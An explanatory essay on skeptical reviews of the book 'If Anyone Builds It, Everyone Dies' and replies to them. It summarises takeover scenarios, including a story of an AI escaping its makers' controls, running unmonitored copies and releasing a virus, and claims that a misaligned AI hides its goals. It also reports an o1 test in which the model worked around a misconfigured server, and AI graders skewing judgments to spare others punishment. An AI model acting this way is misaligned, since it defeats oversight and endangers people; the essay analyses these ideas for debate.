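# Skeptical reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the replies from AI safety researchers

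## What the book argues and who reviewed it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds such an AI with present methods, it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has made versions of this case for about two decades, mostly online and at great length. The book is for readers who are new to the argument.

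Reviewers disagreed about nearly everything in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", including whether it deserved a serious answer. Some doubted that AI will become as capable as the book describes. Others thought the subject distracted from real problems. Many who worry about AI themselves shared the authors' fear but not their certainty. To judge these reviews, readers first need to know what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, because it is easy to refute a similar claim they never made.

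### The title claim

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering, which is finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. A driver on the way to the airport predicts when the light will turn yellow, and steers when she picks the turns that get her to the terminal. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering, except those where people already do about as well as possible. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling, and it doesn't specify which outcomes the mind steers toward. Arriving at a supermarket is good steering if the driver wanted groceries but not if she needed a hospital, so knowing how well a mind steers doesn't tell you what outcome it will pursue.

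In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes the full title claim from the book's introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI at all close to today's.

This claim is conditional. It doesn't cover a superintelligence that engineers built by some future method they properly understood, and it doesn't say when, or whether, anyone will build one. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that someone eventually will, and Kraus gives their reasons: companies are trying, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines below the level of the brain. But a reader can reject that belief and still accept the title claim. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* comes close to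 this position, since its reviewer accepts the title and bets that nobody will manage to build a general superintelligence.

A critic who shows that superintelligence is a century away has shown that there is less reason to hurry, but not that superintelligence would be safe.

The authors separate "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". They consider it hard to predict when and by what route superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict what will happen to people afterwards, a claim the rest of the argument has to justify.

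### The argument in order

The book starts with how companies make AI systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can read it back, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as billions of numbers, called weights, set at random. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how the system receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer in the training data more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the answers are good, but nobody chose the individual weights, and nobody can work out what behaviour they encode by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineer to a parent, who knows how to make a baby but can't tell from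 its DNA how the child will behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a system grown this way can want things. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human player. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and punishes mistakes, and they propose to call this pattern of behaviour "wanting" to win. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the book's companion website, defines wanting as reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They leave open whether the machine feels anything.

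The book argues that training an AI to succeed leads it to want things. A chess engine that gives its queen away tends to lose, so a process that selects for winning will keep whatever makes the engine guard its queen. Success on hard tasks takes tenacity, on this view, so a process that rewards success on many of them will reward tenacity in general. The book gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI tested its model o1 on computer security. The model had to retrieve files by breaking into servers, but the testers had mistakenly left one server off. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. The episode illustrates persistence, but the testers had set the goal, so it does not yet show an AI with strange purposes of its own.

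Some readers stop agreeing at this point. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, the reviewer has no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all.

The book's ice cream argument is that any wants an AI has will not be the ones its makers trained for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar, fat and salt rather than a desire for calories or descendants. An alien who had studied those ancestors might have predicted that modern people would crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people buy ice cream instead. They also buy sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar without providing the energy that the taste evolved to find.

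Two separate things went wrong in that story. Selection led people to want a stand-in for its target, which did no harm while the two went together. Then people gained enough control over their surroundings to get the stand-in without the target. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise come to want something that merely accompanied approval during training, and nobody would notice until the AI had the power to pursue it directly.

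In his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander retells the book's examples about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. With no complications, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly with it around the clock. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. With a somewhat larger one, certain nonsense strings trigger its sense of engagement better than any conversation, the way opioids trigger human pleasure. In the last version, it likes angry partners, for no reason anyone could have guessed beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that the result would match what people want. Safety researchers dispute how far the comparison with evolution holds, since, as Kraus points out, evolution had no engineer who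 could stop the process and run tests.

The book argues that a superintelligence would destroy humanity because it had other uses for matter and energy, not because it hated people. Similarly, most people bear orangutans no ill will, but people destroy their forests because they want the land. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect." The reviewer for The Argument writes that the machines might, for example, use up the oxygen, run industry that gives off too much heat, or make sure that nobody builds a competing AI.

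*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's companion site, lists the hopes that the chapter tries to rebut: that an AI might keep people as trading partners, leave for the rest of a large universe, or discover that the right thing is for everyone to flourish together. The reply to the first two is that an AI that could build better workers than us, and use our resources more efficiently than we do, would gain more by replacing us than by trading with us, and more by taking the Earth than by sparing it. The reply to the third is that intelligence, in the authors' sense, is compatible with any goal. On this account, people survive only if the AI wants them to, even if they pose no threat to it.

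The last step in the argument is that people would lose a contest with the AI. The book compares this to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army, and to a chess game against Stockfish, which a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. It also lists physical advantages: the switches in a chip operate far faster than neurons fire, a program can copy itself in minutes while a new adult takes twenty years, and the copies can work together on one aim without rest. As an example of how a program could get things done in the world, the book cites a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

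The parent who reviewed the book for The Argument found this step the most convincing, citing a five-year-old's attempts to hide a superglue accident. Kraus disagrees, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power and that a rogue AI would face tighter security, other AI systems set to watch it, and perhaps billions of capable AI agents that don't want it to win. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents would side with one another, because nobody would know how to keep them on our side. That answer depends on the ice cream argument, so the two steps are less independent than they look.

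The Argument's reviewer also identifies two premises that the authors rely on but barely defend. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals. If a company could build a system that was superhuman at answering questions and had no goal beyond answering them, the argument would not extend past narrow systems like the chess engine Stockfish. The authors partially reply that companies are deliberately building agents that pursue goals because they are more useful and profitable. The second premise is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense. The case for acting now depends on this premise, but the claim in the book's title does not.

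### The three parts of the book

All of this is in Part 1. Part 2 is a three-chapter story about Sable, a company's new AI. Sable escapes its makers' controls, runs unmonitored copies of itself and releases a virus that gives people cancer, so that people will give it more and more computing power to look for cures. It uses that power to make itself superintelligent, and humanity dies, either from a direct attack or as a side effect of Sable's industrial activity.

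Yudkowsky and Soares say that this story is one illustration and that the real course of events would differ. Alexander still thinks the story is revealing, because it depends on an invented technique that makes Sable much smarter whenever it runs on more chips, which lets a single AI go from safe to deadly before anyone can react. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he writes, that belief is their real disagreement with more moderate people in AI safety, and they should have argued for it.

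In Part 3, they explain why they don't expect engineering to prevent disaster. They compare making a superintelligence safe with three kinds of work that often go wrong. Space probes can't be repaired after launch, nuclear reactors can run away faster than their operators can respond, and computer security teams must defend against opponents who need to find only one flaw. They argue that making a superintelligence safe involves all of these difficulties, with no second chance after a failure. They conclude that nobody should be allowed to try to build one, and propose a worldwide ban enforced by treaty.

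The book has a large online supplement with a page of questions and answers for each chapter. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to stand on its own and contain the entire core argument, so a reviewer can fairly complain if a step is missing from the printed text.

### How sure the authors are

Yudkowsky's best-known estimate of the risk comes from a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. In a profile that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him.

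This is a much bolder claim than the title's. For AI to kill Roose in the way the book describes, somebody must build a superintelligence while he is alive, and it must then kill everyone. The product of those two probabilities can reach 99.5 percent only if each is at least that high. The figure therefore requires near certainty about timing, which the book calls a hard call. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports a similar view from Soares, that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school.

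Yudkowsky and Soares are less clear about how confident they are in the conditional claim itself. Alexander calls MIRI "kind of cagey" about its odds and estimates them at around 95 to 99 percent. Soares told Yascha Mounk of Persuasion that if anyone builds superintelligence, "the most likely outcome" is that everybody dies. Taken literally, that is a weaker claim than the book's "will die", because it would be true even if the probability were 60 percent.

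Other people in the field give lower but still alarming numbers. Alexander's own estimate is below 25 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. These estimates usually allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, so someone could fully accept the claim in the book's title and still put the odds at 20 percent.

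### The reviewers

Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and by early October it was on the New York Times bestseller list. A few days before it came out, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody had to say what was happening and then see how the world responded. Reviewers at newspapers and magazines, who have no stake in the field, disagreed about it. The Guardian made it book of the day, and Tom Whipple of The Times of London found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, and Gareth Watkins wrote in the New Statesman that it was not a serious book. Steven Levy of Wired wrote that the scenarios felt too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

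Capability skeptics doubt that current AI is really intelligent, or that superintelligence is near or even possible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, reviewed the book for The Times Literary Supplement and found the situation worrying, but much less so than the book suggests. Reason, a libertarian magazine, ran a review on the theme that predicting is not the same as acting. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, enjoyed the book but was not convinced that superintelligence is imminent.

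Hype critics object instead that claims of enormous AI power, whether hopeful or fearful, mislead the public and help the industry. Adam Becker, whose review in The Atlantic was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", said Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and not grifters. "They are just wrong," he wrote. *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, presents the hype critics' position at book length, and Marche reviewed it alongside this book. Several critics belong to both camps, since people who think less of the technology are more likely to see the warnings as advertising.

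The researchers and writers who take AI catastrophe seriously were best placed to defend Yudkowsky and Soares against the skeptics, but they often disagreed with the book themselves. Alexander recommends it as an introduction but dislikes its story and doubts that catastrophe is as likely as it claims. The reviewer for The Argument thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, but calls the book the most frustrating one in several years. Kraus, who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, thinks its central thesis is unproven but that even a small chance of extinction is too high. Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises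 people on careers in fields such as AI safety, lists further critiques by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill.

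## How to tell an objection to the argument from a rejection of its framing

Harsh reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" tend to mix two kinds of complaint. An objection to the argument, if true, makes one of the book's premises or the title claim itself less likely. An objection to the framing concerns the authors, their tone, their motives or their choice of subject, and it can be entirely fair while every premise stands. Four questions help to separate them:

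1. Does the objection concern the book's reasoning, the title claim or the ban?
2. Which premise does it deny?
3. If it were true, would the title claim become less likely?
4. Does the reviewer state the claim in a form that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept?

### Reasoning, title claim and ban

In *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (IABIED is the usual abbreviation of the book's title), Kendiukhov (2025) complained that critics on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, were conflating three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that the title claim is true, and that the world should shut AI development down in the way the book proposes.

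A reviewer can find the book's argument bad and still accept its conclusion. Someone who gives the title claim only even odds can also still want the ban. The Argument reports Yudkowsky's own comparison, that if you think a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards.

Kendiukhov also makes the bolder claim that the book's title would hold even if more than 95 percent of its specific arguments were wrong. He reasons that a good outcome requires people to solve many hard, independent problems quickly and at the same time, so refuting what the book says about one problem leaves the others in place. This seems too generous to the book, because a reader should usually become less sure of a claim when most of the arguments for it fail.

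It is fair, though, for him to ask critics why rejecting the book's arguments justifies rejecting the title claim or the ban. He suggests some possible answers. One is that the flaws in the arguments bring the probability of doom below some threshold. Another is that a ban would have such serious downsides that only certainty could justify it, which is an objection to the ban but doesn't challenge the title claim. He adds that an unrealistic ban can still be desirable.

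### The premises

To say which premise an objection denies, a reader needs a list of premises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, provide a usable one. Their paper is about how decision-makers could show that they understand an AI system well enough to decide whether to deploy it, and they chose the book as a hard test of their method. They reduce its case to the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it causes "civilisational catastrophe". Under that claim they put four subclaims, all of which must hold:

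- Reachable: current techniques can produce superintelligence, because capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier blocks the way.
- Unaligned: AI systems grown by training do not have goals compatible with human survival. Nobody can specify or inspect those goals, almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power, and an AI that is merely indifferent to people is enough to kill them.
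- Overpowers: a misaligned superintelligence defeats human oversight, by gaining a decisive advantage over humanity and escaping containment.
- Irreversible: the first lethal failure is final, and the AI conceals its misalignment until people have already lost control, so nobody gets a usable warning.

Barrett and colleagues call this "one interpretation", and it needs some adjustment because a civilisational catastrophe could leave survivors. A critic who expects a superintelligence to wreck civilisation but not kill everybody disagrees with the book's title but agrees with Barrett and colleagues' version of it.

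Reachable also doesn't belong in the argument for the title claim, which is conditional and so rests only on Unaligned, Overpowers and Irreversible. Reachable matters to the case for the ban, since there is little point in prohibiting what nobody can build. That case also depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

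The assumption that a superintelligence would have long-term goals is only partly visible in the list. It is one of the two assumptions that Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, found barely defended. A critic who rejects it is denying the subclaim Unaligned, though the subclaim's wording doesn't make that obvious.

Barrett and colleagues do not endorse the case they lay out. They suspect that nobody could fully dismiss all the serious counter-arguments to it.

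### How much one denial is worth

If extinction requires all three subclaims that support the title, its probability is the probability of Unaligned, times the probability of Overpowers given Unaligned, times the probability of Irreversible given both. A reader who puts each of these at 90 percent should put the title claim at about 73 percent, and one who puts each at 80 percent should put it at about 51 percent. Soares told the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that his own figure was "above 95 percent", which requires the three probabilities to average more than 98 percent.

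A critic can undermine the authors' confidence without refuting anything, by giving decent reasons for moderate doubt at each step. That still leaves humanity with only about an even chance of survival. To make the title claim unlikely, a critic has to cast serious doubt on at least one subclaim or substantial doubt on several.

Kendiukhov is partly right, because an objection to a single supporting argument may achieve much less. Even if the comparison between training and evolution is poor, Unaligned might still be true because engineers can't inspect the goals of the systems they train.

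None of this helps if the reviewer has refuted a claim the book doesn't make. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz avoids this in *Book Review* by writing out the title with its conditions in brackets, including "using anything close to current techniques". He would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees, so readers know exactly where he disagrees with the book. Critics who leave out the conditions, or who describe an indifferent machine as a hateful one, make the claim seem easier to reject than it is.

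### Levy, Leslie and Byron

Steven Levy wrote in Wired that his gut feeling was that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true. He doubts the title claim without denying any premise. Levy has covered technology for a long time, so his sense of what is plausible counts for something, but it gives a reader nothing to check. "Bizarre" also fits the illustrative story of Sable better than it fits Unaligned or Overpowers.

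Levy thought Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals for preventing disaster were even more improbable than "the idea that software will murder us all". He was doubting whether governments will adopt the ban, not whether they should. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept the word "murder", because in their account people die when a machine has other uses for the planet, but Levy was probably not trying to be exact.

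In his review in The Observer, Ian Leslie doubted that superintelligence is imminent and was not convinced that it would probably lead to humanity's demise if it did emerge. The first doubt concerns Reachable, and it weakens the case for an urgent ban without affecting the title claim. The second contradicts the title claim directly, so it is fully an objection to the argument. Its strength depends on which subclaim his reasons count against. If he thinks people could keep a misaligned superintelligence in check, he is denying Overpowers. If he thinks it would turn out friendly, he is denying Unaligned, and evidence against one of these is not evidence against the other. Leslie also wrote that the authors tell their story with "barely suppressed glee", which may be true but doesn't bear on the argument.

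Grace Byron's review for The Washington Post, part of which ran in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, is largely about the authors' manner. She says that the parables at the start of each chapter sometimes read like gibberish, and that the book resembles a disgruntled letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". She also brings up Roko's Basilisk, a notorious idea from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it, though she grants that the book mostly avoids such things. These criticisms could all be correct without making the title claim any less likely.

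Two of her remarks concern the ban. She says the book's instructions are vague, which is a reasonable complaint about a policy proposal. She also says AI is here and "there's no undoing that", but the ban would stop work towards superintelligence, which does not exist yet.

Byron's summary of the argument is half right. She writes that on Yudkowsky's view AI will "seek to destroy humanity", then explains that it might have better uses for our atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the explanation but reject the word "seek". The difference matters because many sensible people find malevolent machines implausible and may put the book down before reaching its actual argument.

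### Reviews that do both

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* also mentions Roko's Basilisk, and its author can't forget that the book comes from "the same community of nerds" that produced the idea. But the essay also objects to the book's argument. On whether Stockfish really "wants" to win, Yudkowsky and Soares say only "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay replies that it "matters predictively" whether an AI is conscious, because much of the book's argument makes sense only if it is.

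The Hinternet's claim that a machine needs consciousness to pursue goals denies part of Unaligned, and if it were true, the title claim would be much less likely. But Stockfish defends its queen and wins games, and nobody supposes it is conscious. The Hinternet would have to show why pursuing goals in the wider world requires consciousness when playing chess doesn't. The jibe about nerds adds nothing to the objection either way.

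New evidence can strengthen or weaken an objection to the argument. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. On reposting the review, the writer said that a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, suggested this might be starting to happen. When Anthropic told AI models grading transcripts that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author "punished", the models gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. When Anthropic told them instead that a positive judgment would bring the punishment, the rate fell to 3 percent.

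Something other than accuracy evidently influenced the grades. This is modest support for the book at best, since wanting to spare others is hardly sinister. Still, the result bears on one of the book's premises, and the reviewer treated it that way. But experiments on AI models won't settle the complaint in the review's subtitle that the cause of AI safety "deserves better than this".

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander deliberately separates the two kinds of dispute, promising to answer Pinker's "meaty arguments" before moving on to "directly impugning your honor". Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that successive models become more intelligent and will at some point surpass people. This is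 a good answer if Pinker is denying Reachable, but a weaker one if he is denying Overpowers, because a mind more intelligent than ours might still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

### Readers who cannot check the argument

Piper says that when a book claims we are all going to die, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. She sets aside Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of the AI world as not worth her readers' time. This approach is hard to fault for a reviewer who can assess the argument.

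Most readers can't judge the premises themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and the authors' reliability is evidence for that decision. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls this an exceptionally difficult time for the average person to follow AI, with smart people disagreeing about whether it will kill us.

Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions one of Yudkowsky's failed predictions and then warns that you can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right." A bad record should make readers less willing to accept a premise on the authors' word, but it doesn't affect premises readers can check for themselves, such as that Stockfish beats people at chess. The book also calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's goals would match ours. The strength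 of that phrase comes partly from the authors' judgment, so their record matters there.

It is harder to say whom a reader should trust instead. Engineers usually justify deferring to a colleague by citing that person's demonstrated competence. Barrett and colleagues note that this justification weakens when nobody has expertise in a system because it doesn't exist yet. That applies to deferring to the book's confident critics and to the staff of AI companies as well.

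A history of failed prophecies is evidence of a similar kind. Shariatmadari lists Malthus on population and the Y2K computer bug. Such a list doesn't dispute any premise of the argument, but it gives readers a low starting estimate of the risk, which they can adjust after examining the reasons. How low depends on which prophecies belong on the list. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light were changing city life. The closest thing was intellectuals' worry that coal would run out, which the public barely noticed. If that is right, people have not been predicting doom from technology for as long as critics sometimes imply. A record of past predictions also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

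Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) challenges the distinction. It says that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". The essay responds to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger's statement that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. It objects that journalists assumed the technology's makers must know best, and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

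Prospect's complaint has force against a number given without an argument. If Hubinger's job is the only reason to believe his figure, then doubting that the job gives him that kind of knowledge removes that reason, though it doesn't show that the figure is too high. But Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument, which a reader could assess without knowing who wrote it, so the complaint applies more to the news coverage than to the book.

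### Whole worldviews

Samuel, who trained in philosophy, worries about judging premises one by one. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she says she found the book alarmingly persuasive, then found its opponents persuasive too. She compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. The opponents, whom she calls "normalists", expect AI to matter the way electricity did. She argues that each side has a worldview whose assumptions, evidence, methods of interpretation and prediction, and values "interlock".

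At least some people who see AI as a normal technology would agree. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes two of them, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say their essay has the "unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

It is still useful to ask which premise an objection denies, because Samuel doesn't claim that the parts interlock completely. She thinks that a plausible story can hide a faulty part, and that to find it "you have to pick the story apart". But examining the premises separately requires more care about what counts as evidence. Samuel reports that chatbots went on flattering users in dangerous ways after companies had tried to stop them. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's assumptions will see a small-scale case of misalignment, while a normalist can see a product defect that companies and regulators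 will gradually fix. The flattery alone doesn't show which reading is right. It would be more useful to know whether such defects shrink or grow as models become more capable, because the two sides might predict different trends.

The subclaims also depend on one another. If AI improves gradually, people may live through many smaller failures and learn from them, which makes Irreversible less likely to be true. If it improves in a sudden jump, as Sable does in the book, they may have no chance to learn. A critic who argues that progress will be slow and steady can therefore be objecting to the title claim, even though the objection seems to be only about timing.

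Readers' values mostly affect how they judge the ban, and don't change the chance that a superintelligence would kill them. Yudkowsky told Samuel that he still thinks superintelligence is desirable in principle, because he sees no other way for our species to colonise the galaxies. A reader who supports a ban gives up less if they don't care about the galaxies, and more if they hope AI will soon cure cancer.

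## The objection that superintelligence is not coming

Many of the book's harshest critics doubt that anyone will ever build a superintelligence. They reject Reachable, the subclaim that current techniques can produce one. Some dismiss it with a joke, while others have a detailed theory of how technology changes society. If that theory is right, the title claim is doubtful too.

### Autocomplete and the missing definition

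In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Dave Karpf discussed the book with Adam Becker, the astrophysicist and science writer who had reviewed it for The Atlantic. The title compares a language model to the phone feature that guesses your next word. That is a fair description of how training begins, since these models learn by predicting the next piece of text, but it leaves out what a system must be able to do to predict well. If the sum "4,817 + 2,956" never appeared in a model's training data, the model can't look up the answer, so it has to add to continue the line reliably. Autocomplete that could do enough arithmetic, chemistry and programming would be formidable. A critic who denies Reachable has to explain where the improvement stops.

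Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes two blunter dismissals. Tyler Austin Harper, a staff writer at The Atlantic, argued that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and the magazine N+1 called the word "intelligence" the industry's foremost feat of marketing. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on machines getting results. The chess program Stockfish presumably doesn't understand chess in Harper's sense, and it still wins. Harper may be right about understanding, but to answer the argument he would have to name results that a machine without it can never get.

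Karpf makes a different complaint in his written notes on the conversation. He says the basic problem is that the authors "can't define intelligence" and dismiss the question, which leaves them building "intellectual sandcastles".

Taken literally, this is false. On page 20, the book defines intelligence as prediction and steering, and Becker quotes its definition of superintelligence in his review. In the book's online supplement, under *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend defining intelligence by what it does. They say that a physicist asked what an engine is might point at a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then at a rock as something that isn't one. She might also say that an engine turns other kinds of energy into motion. That definition works even though the insides of a rocket and a hamster have little in common.

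The comparison also exposes a weakness in the definition, because nobody has a unit for steering. Engineers can measure an engine's output in watts and say that one engine is twice as powerful as another. Without a similar unit, readers can use the definition to decide which things count as intelligent, but not to measure how intelligent a particular machine is. This is the fair version of Karpf's complaint, and it matters most for judging whether superintelligence is close.

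*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, gives a second answer. It argues that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not he understands the chemistry. Likewise, if machines cover the Earth with their own infrastructure and boil the oceans with waste heat, we die whether or not anyone has defined "intelligence" precisely. This is a good reply to a critic who thinks that a vague word makes a danger unreal, but it doesn't address a critic who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

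People at MIRI also define superintelligence in different ways. The book's definition covers "almost every" problem, while Soares told Mounk that a superintelligence is better than the best human at "every mental task". Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on Clearer Thinking that he doesn't think there is one standard definition. He defined superintelligence as better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. That is much harder to meet than the book's definition, which is the one the title claim uses. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that anyone will build an AI that meets Bourgon's definition while accepting that someone might build one that meets the book's.

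### Einstein, Fischer and the bat

Becker has a better argument than the missing definition. In *Infinity quest*, a MaRS podcast episode, he called superintelligent AI "both ill-defined and not something that anybody knows how to build". He explains why he thinks it ill-defined in his Atlantic review, which David Stephen quotes at length in Irish Tech News. Becker argues that the human ability to predict and steer isn't a single skill, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares assume that intelligence is "a discrete, measurable concept" and that resources and processing power will increase it. Einstein wasn't a great novelist, and the chess champion Bobby Fischer was a paranoid conspiracy theorist. Most people can do many mental tasks that bats can't, but no person can match a bat at hunting by echolocation. Becker considers the idea of superintelligence the largest hole in the book's logic.

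A philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, states the underlying problem more exactly. People who say that intelligence is growing exponentially may picture a graph of intelligence over time. Such a graph makes sense only if minds can be ranked in a single order from less to more intelligent, and they can't be if intelligence is a bundle of abilities that vary separately.

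Suppose, though, that someone scores Einstein and Fischer on a long list of problems. Einstein wins at physics and Fischer at chess, so which of them is more intelligent depends on how much physics and chess count. A machine that beats both men at every problem on the list comes out ahead however the problems are weighted. The book's definition compares minds problem by problem in this way, so it doesn't need the single scale that Becker attacks. Because the definition includes the word "almost", a critic could put all the weight on the few problems where people still win, but would need a reason to think those few decide who survives.

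Becker's point is a stronger objection to the belief that AI will keep getting smarter until it reaches superintelligence. If abilities develop separately, a machine that is superhuman at mathematics may remain poor at managing a project or sensing the mood of a group, and progress in mathematics is little evidence of progress in the others. The abilities that lag might be ones an AI would need to overpower people. People could then have years to learn from living alongside machines that are brilliant at some tasks and incompetent at others. But a system might do terrible harm long before it met the book's definition of superintelligence, because nobody has shown that causing such harm requires every ability on the list.

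Steven Pinker makes a similar objection. He complains that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and smart humans up to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". The book's argument requires much less than omniscience. Alexander also says that at each new version of GPT since about 2019, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. That record is a reason to discount Pinker's next prediction of a limit, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

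Becker also objects that the book cites no scientific literature for its view of intelligence, and says it can't because scientists have no consensus. Stephen replies that there is no settled science of human intelligence either, so critics have no basis for dismissing the risks of machine intelligence. This proves less than Stephen wants, because if nobody has a good theory of intelligence, nobody can rule superintelligence out or be confident that it is coming.

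Becker writes in his summary of the book that an AI's goals would be incompatible with human life "without careful training", and that Yudkowsky and Soares see a complete shutdown of AI research as the only solution. But they think nobody yet knows how to train an AI carefully enough, and they want to stop work towards superintelligence, not all AI research. Becker's other main charge, which Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* takes up, is that prophets of doom serve the same interests as prophets of salvation. That charge has no bearing on whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

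Becker's own book, *More Everything Forever*, does not supply the technical case either. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who admires the book, says in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* that it "is not about AI as a working technology". It is about AI as an idea, and the old hopes of immortality and abundance that people have attached to it.

### How computers would get there

Oscar Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, complains that the authors never examine what an AI does when it plays chess or predicts a protein's structure, and so never ask whether the same operation would succeed elsewhere. He says this operation is finding correlations. The machine counts how often items appear near each other in a dataset, such as words in the text of the internet, and then reproduces the most frequent combinations. Davies sees no evidence that innovation works that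 way. He thinks scientific discovery has no clear dataset, method or goal, and that the authors simply assume success at chess will carry over.

He is wrong about how these systems work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-word sequences, so a table of how often each had occurred would be almost entirely empty. A model that only tallied could not continue most of the long passages people give it. It has to learn patterns that apply to text it has never seen, and the error matters because the dispute is about how far those patterns reach. Chess fits his description even less well, because Stockfish searches through millions of possible continuations from the current position.

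Davies also too quickly dismisses the book's claim that nobody understands how the numbers inside a model make it talk. He answers that people wrote the program, and that the program specifies what it does. But people wrote the training procedure, not the weights it produces. Knowing that a model finds correlations is a bit like knowing that a brain passes electrical signals, which is true but doesn't tell you whether the person can do physics.

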